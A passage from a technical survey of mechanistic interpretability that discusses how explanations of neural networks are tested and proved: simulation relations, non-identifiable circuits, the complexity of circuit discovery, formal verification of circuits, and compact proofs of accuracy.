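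One example is a circuit that receives two pairs of bits and checks whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. The natural program checks each pair and compares the results. The circuit computes d₁, which records whether the first pair is equal, and d₂, which is the final answer computed directly from all four bits. It never checks the second pair separately. Yet α can recover whether the second pair is equal by checking whether d₁ and d₂ are the same, so the natural program passes the stepwise test exactly. Restricting α to a linear function with a threshold would rule this out, because no straight line separates the cases where d₁ = d₂ from those where d₁ ≠ d₂.

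Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. They imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child has learned the general program, we should expect success on pairs of arrows too, once the child can tell up from down. A contrived mapping does not support this prediction, because nothing ensures it will assign the right states to arrows. They therefore favour simple algorithms whose variables correspond to quantities the system uses. They also cite experiments in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how language models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task.

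The failure on new names in the indirect-object experiment fits this view. A researcher can apply the same idea by fixing α and then measuring precision on inputs not used to choose it. This makes the standard a matter of degree, since an explanation may generalise to new names but not to new sentence structures. The test is also little help in a small, closed domain, where there are no new inputs to predict.

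### Explanations that pass for free

Some explanations pass without an elaborate mapping. If the explanation is the network itself and α is the identity map, the precision is 0. An explanation that permits every next state also has a precision of 0 when the relation is one-way from the network. The counting program has a precision of 0.1 on the counting network, so ranking by error alone would place it below both.

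A size score penalises copies of the network and lookup tables, which can match a network exactly on a finite domain if no two inputs share an activation. For the network that adds numbers modulo 113, a table of intermediate states would need 12,769 rows, one for each pair of inputs, whereas a formula fits on a line. The score should include α as well as the program, because otherwise a researcher could make the program tiny by moving all the computation into α. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, so some measured the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors.

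Vague explanations can be very short, so they need a score other than length. One option is log₂ of the number of next states that each step allows, measured in bits. The counting program allows only one count and one output, so it scores 0 bits at both steps. An explanation that allows any count from 0 to 2, followed by an output of 0 or 1, scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at the hidden step and 1 bit at the output.

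For explanations that predict a single value, researchers can compare the error with that of a constant guess. The share of variance explained does this:

1 − E[(s − ŝ)²] / E[(s − s̄)²],

where s is the network's value, ŝ is the prediction and s̄ is the average of s. A constant guess at the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. If the four pairs of bits in the counting network are equally likely and x₃ is uniform between 0 and 1, the counting program scores 0.993 at the hidden step. A copy of the network scores 1, so this measure cannot replace a size score.

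A short, accurate explanation can still have misleading names for its states. If someone renames a program's "noun" state to "verb" and changes α to match, every comparison comes out as before. To justify a name, the researcher has to show which inputs lead to the state and how the state affects the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a method that describes activations in English. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and another reconstructs the activation from the text. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. This score measures whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A false sentence can identify the activation as well as a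 true one if the second model has learned which activation goes with it.

The method's developers also tested some descriptions by intervention. In one case, the description of an activation in the middle of a rhyming couplet indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than an accurate reconstruction, because it links the description's content to what the model does next.

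### Inputs that always agree

An explanation can also pass with a simple α, few states and definite predictions, yet be wrong about which input matters. Suppose a network receives two bits, copies x₁ to the hidden unit h₁ and x₂ to the hidden unit h₂, and outputs h₁. The domain contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). A proposed explanation starts with one bit, copies it to an intermediate variable and outputs that variable. If α reads the starting bit from x₁ and the intermediate variable from h₁, the explanation is correct. If α reads the starting bit from x₂ instead, the explanation still passes, because x₁ and x₂ are equal on both inputs, but it wrongly implies that the output depends on x₂.

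This false version passes the stepwise test with precision 0, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Interventions on the intermediate variable don't expose the error either. If we set h₁ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network and the explanation both output 1. But the explanation wrongly implies that x₂ determines the output. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Giving the program both input bits would not help, since it could still copy x₂ and pass.

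The explanation predicts every state and output on its stated domain, but it fails whenever the two bits differ.

The explanation could instead include an explicit condition, "provided that x₁ = x₂". Networks learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so researchers need a way to describe typical behaviour without making claims about other inputs. The condition prevents the false prediction for (1, 0), but it does not correct the claim about x₂.

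Matching a network on a finite set of inputs does not guarantee that an explanation will match it on others. Given any network and any explanation that matches it on n inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but adds 1 to every value on one further input. All explanations therefore depend on assumptions about untested inputs. In this example, however, the explanation is also wrong on the tested input (1, 1), where it attributes the output to x₂ although the output comes from x₁.

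In a network this small, a researcher can tell from the weights which input h₁ copies. In a larger one, the most direct solution is to extend the domain with inputs that separate the two candidates. With text, a researcher can usually write such inputs instead of relying on a random sample. If the bits differ on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing none where they differ.

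### Many explanations for one network

Breaking one correlation removes one false explanation, but many others may remain. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in their small exclusive-or network had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total. All of these satisfy the commuting square exactly, so a test that tolerates some error would accept them too, and possibly others.

Even tests with interventions can fail to determine which algorithm a network implements and where. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build exclusive-or from simpler gates and tested two of them on the same network. They found 159 ways to assign the gates to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network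 represents each variable.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other gates and network sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal assignment of an algorithm's gates to neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. In a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

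Some of these conflicts arise because the readings are limited to zeros and ones. Suppose two hidden units both hold the sum x₁ + x₂. We can read the first as "at least one input is 1", with a threshold of 0.5, and the second as "both inputs are 1", with a threshold of 1.5. Exclusive-or is true when the first statement holds and the second does not. Swapping the two readings gives an equally consistent explanation that contradicts this one about what each unit represents. The conflict disappears if the explanation can use whole numbers, because we can then read both units as the same count. Richer states will not remove every conflict, though, and they make the explanation larger.

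Choosing the smallest circuit would not have settled the matter in these experiments either, because neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would make sense to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They also suggest requiring researchers to justify what a circuit omits, and checking each explanation against several criteria.

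A more pragmatic response is to accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behavior well or helps someone control it. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This response works best when the explanations agree on every question the user cares about. If two explanations conflict about a unit that a developer wants to edit, the developer has to know which one is right.

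The measure that He and colleagues use to calculate how many trials a claim needs also shows which claims an experiment can settle. If even the best available experiments give no information for distinguishing the real mechanism from one that would make the claim false, any procedure with a false-positive rate of at most 5% will assert the claim at most 5% of the time, even when the claim is true and no matter how much data is collected.

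In the simple case of the network with two equal inputs, someone without access to the weights cannot establish on the original domain that h₁ copies x₁, because a network in which h₁ copies x₂ would produce the same recordings. Changing x₁ alone distinguishes the two networks in a single trial.

Claims that are compatible with several explanations are easier to establish. He et al. tested claims of the form "some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer" in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A set counted if replacing its activations with those from another prompt changed the answer accordingly in more than a stated fraction of cases. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. One successful set proves such a claim, even if other sets also work.

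Showing that no smaller set of heads is sufficient meant ruling out every smaller set, and ruling out all pairs in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The exact size of the smallest sufficient set was established for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from the same family could all name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed three. These results establish how many heads the answer depends on, but not what the heads compute or whether another set of the same size would also work.

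## What it costs to prove a relation

The experiments on attention heads tested claims on samples of inputs. Finding an explanation is a separate task, and so is proving that a relation holds for every input in a region. Testing samples takes by far the least computation, because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but it can never rule out a small failure rate. The computation needed to find an explanation or prove a relation can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

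### Searching for an explanation

If a system has a manageable number of states, a computer can quickly find its smallest bisimilar model. The method, partition refinement, starts by grouping the states by observation. It then splits the groups, as Prabhakar's algorithm for merging neurons does, until each one can serve as a single state of the model. In 1987 Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan published a version whose running time is proportional to m log n, for n states and m moves. A system with a million states and two moves from each would need roughly 40 million basic operations, which would take a computer about a second.

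A network has far too many states for this, even on a coarse grid. Researchers therefore search among its components, but the number of combinations is also huge. A network with only 31 neurons has 2³¹ (about two billion) subsets of neurons, each a possible circuit.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard many such searches are for MLPs. Finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one given input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because one only has to run it, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult,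 since it may fail on only one of exponentially many inputs.

Both problems stay hard in shallow networks. No efficient algorithm can guarantee even a circuit that is nearly as small as possible, under any of the five notions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues consider.

A quasi-minimal circuit can be found efficiently. It gives the right output on the chosen input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain many superfluous neurons. To find one, a researcher lists the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the circuit. For a million neurons, a binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular discovery methods, which go through components one at a time and delete those whose removal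 changes little, are well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Even in networks with only a few neurons per layer, Méloux and colleagues had too many circuits to examine them all, so they examined only those that left out more than 30% of the components.

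### Proving a claim about every input

A researcher who already has an explanation doesn't have to search for one, but still has to prove that the relation holds across the whole domain. Trying every input works if the domain is a short list, but if it is a continuous region, a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs at once.

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and checking it for violations of a linear bound is routine. However, m neurons can have up to 2ᵐ on–off patterns, and Hadad and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard. Because a proposed violation is easy to check, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. In practice, verifiers compute bounds that cover many patterns together, and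 consider a neuron's two states separately only where these bounds are too loose.

It can be just as hard to prove that an explanation can safely leave something out. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when one can remove an input from a fixed system and still recover all its decisions. If the system is a compact logic circuit, checking a single removal is coNP-complete. Two cases that differ only in the removed input and require different decisions show that the input can't be removed, but there may be no short proof that no such pair exists.

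Simas shows how testing on samples differs from proof, using a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values. The classifier is a decision tree, so Simas could establish this without trying every combination. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs with the same prediction, so it is enough to compare the leaves in pairs. If two leaves with different predictions overlap on all the retained blocks, those blocks cannot determine the prediction. A transformer doesn't come with such a list of boxes, so the explanation has to provide the structure that makes a proof manageable.

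### One layer at a time

A simulation relation provides some of this structure by reducing a claim about whole runs to claims about single steps. Suppose a network has 12 layers, and ten neurons in each layer can be either on or off within the domain. A proof about the whole network may have to cover 2¹²⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10³⁶. Twelve proofs, one per layer, have to cover at most 12 × 2¹⁰ patterns in total, or about 12,000.

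In return, each of the twelve proofs must cover every pair of states in the relation, including pairs that no input produces. For example, let x₁ be a bit and x₃ a number between 0 and 1, and suppose a network computes

h₁ = x₁ + 0.1·x₃, h₂ = 0.1·x₃, y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y always equals x₁. The explanation is that the network stores x₁ in h₁ and then outputs it. Suppose the relation pairs a hidden state with the stored bit whenever h₁ is between x₁ and x₁ + 0.1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.1. This relation includes the state h₁ = x₁, h₂ = 0.1, which no input produces and from which the network would output x₁ − 0.1. A proof of the output step can therefore guarantee only that the output is within 0.1 of x₁, although the true error is zero. In a deep network, these overestimates of the error can build up from layer to layer.

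The researcher can repair the proof by adding the condition h₁ − h₂ = x₁ to the relation. The first step always establishes this condition, and the second step then gives x₁ exactly. But the researcher has to know that h₂ cancels the x₃ term in h₁ to think of this condition. The original explanation omits that fact, so the loose bound points to a gap in the explanation.

It also matters where a proof measures the local error. The earlier bound on the accumulated error started each step from the network's state, then passed the old mismatch through the explanation's step. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the opposite split. Let eᵢ now be the distance between the network's activation xᵢ and the activation γᵢ(qᵢ) that one reconstructs from the explanation's state. Then

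eᵢ ≤ Kᵢ·eᵢ₋₁ + ‖fᵢ(γᵢ₋₁(qᵢ₋₁)) − γᵢ(qᵢ)‖,

where Kᵢ is the largest factor by which layer i of the network can magnify a difference. The last term depends only on the explanation's states, so if there are finitely many of them, one can check them all. In the counting network, values of 0, 1 and 2 for s give outputs of 0, 1 and 0, exactly as the program predicts, and the step from s to y never magnifies a difference. Three evaluations and a bound on the slope therefore prove that an error of 0.1 in the count leads to an error of at most 0.1 in the output.

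This approach is difficult for large layers because the factor Kᵢ describes the worst direction anywhere in the space of activations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the inequality to crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but for a full model they exclude nothing.

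Ladner and Althoff use a verifier on one layer of GPT-2 at a time. They start with a sentence and the variations made by replacing its words with synonyms. For each layer, they construct a continuous set that contains the activations these variations produce. They then look for the smallest δ for which the verifier can prove that, on this set, a sparse replacement never differs from the original by more than δ in any coordinate. A separate search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the largest true difference.

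In layer 1, the proved δ for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from a few active features, was below 1. Replacing words with synonyms changes the model's own activations by about as much. Both limits rose in later layers, so the larger bounds there reflect less accurate replacements and not only a weakness of the verifier.

These proofs do not yet combine into one proof for the whole model. In a simulation proof, every state layer 1 can produce must belong to the set of inputs covered by the proof for layer 2. Ladner and Althoff construct each layer's input set separately, because current verifiers cannot propagate a set of inputs through the whole model.

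Training can make proofs easier. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the verifier's bound small, which reduced the proved δ by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were proved to stay in the top 20 under every variation in wording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. A replacement can therefore be close to the network even if the features a person would read from it change with the wording.

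### Verifying the network and the circuit together

Hadad and colleagues verify the outputs of much smaller networks directly, without layer-by-layer relations. They join the network and the circuit into a single network, as Xiang and Shao did for compressed networks, and set the activations outside the circuit to zero. The verifier then compares the network's and the circuit's scores for the correct class. During the search, each attempt to delete a component requires a new proof.

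The table compares the certified circuits, all of which stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, with those from the sampled search.

| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuits that held up | Average size, sampled and certified | Seconds per circuit, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 and 612 |
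| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 and 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 and 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

For the digits, certification took about 2,000 times as long, at about 20 seconds per neuron. The percentages for sampled circuits exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

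The size of the region strongly affects the results. In the table, each pixel of a digit can vary by 0.01. When the researchers halved this range, 46% of the sampled circuits passed. When they increased it to 0.05, none did, and the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. Those certificates are valid, but a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little.

The results also depend on how outputs are compared. When all ten class scores had to stay within a tolerance, 6% of the sampled circuits met the criterion, and the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons. Those figures changed to 73% and 12 neurons when the correct class only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up.

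None of these tests compares intermediate states, but the joint network could include them. If the abstraction map α is linear, a researcher can attach it as an extra output without adding on-off patterns for the verifier to check. A flexible, non-linear α would add many, which is another reason to prefer simple maps. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a circuit with named states.

### Rebuilding a circuit so that a proof is possible

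In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved claims about a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after changing the model. The task is to close a quotation with whichever mark, single or double, opened it.

Somani first trained a version of GPT-2 with components that are easier to verify, then removed its normalisation steps, which divide by a quantity that depends on the data. Removing them barely affected performance. Learned attention was still a problem because it multiplies activations together, and these products are much harder to verify than linear functions. Somani therefore replaced the important attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend from only the tokens and their positions. In the final version, Somani trained only the weights that carry information through these heads.

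The resulting circuit has three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one program head to the output. In 66.6 seconds, Somani proved four properties for 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the right mark.
- The choice does not depend on the quoted content.
- Each edge is necessary for at least some prompts.
- Changing any entries of the final activation vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

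An earlier method needed about 494 seconds to encode a single prompt, so the whole set would have taken more than a week. The faster method works because fixing the prompt also fixes which positions the program reads. Somani then determines which neurons are on, which leaves only exact arithmetic. The proof for the choice of mark therefore amounts to trying every prompt on the list. Only the last property covers a continuous region.

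These proofs are about the rebuilt circuit and do not show how the original attention heads worked. Before Somani inserted any programs, removing the two heads that the search had selected still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model had another route to the answer, which the rebuilt model still has. The three-edge circuit therefore describes its own behavior exactly but only partly explains how the full model reaches its answers.

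In earlier attempts, Somani retrained the whole model after inserting the programs. The model then answered all the prompts correctly, but removing the programs did not change its answers. A proof about the outputs would have succeeded even though the model did not need the programs that supposedly explained it.

Somani did not verify a circuit of this size for a second task, choosing the right closing bracket, which requires the same operation as closing a quotation but with different symbols. In two attempts, small circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them gave the right answer on 247 and then 255 of 256 new prompts. A third circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. One failure in 256 barely lowers an average score, but a proof has to account for it.

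### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that a circuit will not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They run an ordinary discovery method many times, each time on a new random subset that leaves out each example with probability p. The certified circuit contains the components found in more than a fraction τ of these runs.

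The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose somebody replaces r of the examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the search then sees the same data as before. The share of runs that include a given component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ still has a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

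r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, for example, no four replacements can overturn the vote for a component. The researcher has to run the search many times, but each run uses only about a tenth of the examples.

In tests on image and language models, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate. This suggests that unstable components are often irrelevant to the task. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, since a discovery method that ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable. Ladner and Althoff make the same point about a sparse replacement whose active features never change. A simulation test would still require comparing the certified circuit with the network.

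### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The length of a proof can also measure understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy and ask how much an explanation can shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

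Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences proves its exact accuracy without using any explanation of how the model works. The other proofs use progressively more of the explanation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention to avoid checking numbers in threes | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

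The second proof relies on how attention averages over positions. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The third proof reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but it replaces parts of the model with simplified versions. Wherever these may differ from the model, the proof has to assume the most harmful difference, just as a simulation relation has to hold for every value of a disturbance.

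If two proofs are equally long, a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation. Gross and colleagues found this pattern across their models, proving higher accuracy for those in which attention came closer to depending only on the size of the number. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the same standard to compare its explanation with earlier ones for networks that combine permutations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

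Explanations that pass a simulation test trivially also do badly when judged by proof length. Calculating a copy's accuracy takes as long as calculating the network's, a lookup table has to be checked row by row, and a program that permits every next state can't be used to prove anything about accuracy. However, a proof of accuracy doesn't give an error for each intermediate state, so it cannot replace a stepwise comparison.

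The greatest obstacle is again that errors accumulate. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, a product of four matrices largely determines the attention, and this product is very close to a much simpler matrix. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the bound on accuracy became trivial.

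Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often behave like random noise, so there is no short reason why they don't build up. If so, an accurate explanation may have no short worst-case proof, and failing to find one would be weak evidence against the explanation. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical errors.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

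Published proofs cover systems much smaller than current language models. The network for handwritten digits that Hadad and colleagues verified has 10,479 parameters. Their network for everyday objects has somewhat more than 200,000, nearly all in one layer. By comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Hadad and colleagues use an existing verifier and expect their method to apply to more networks as verifiers improve.

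At the scale of GPT-2, proofs have covered one layer at a time or a rebuilt circuit on a fixed list of prompts. They concern activations or the choice of a single token, not text generated over many steps. Barez and colleagues say such long outputs are one reason mechanistic analysis scales poorly, because the relevant interactions extend over the whole text and are hard to isolate. A proof about a long output must also cover another pass through the network for each new token, and errors can grow across these passes.
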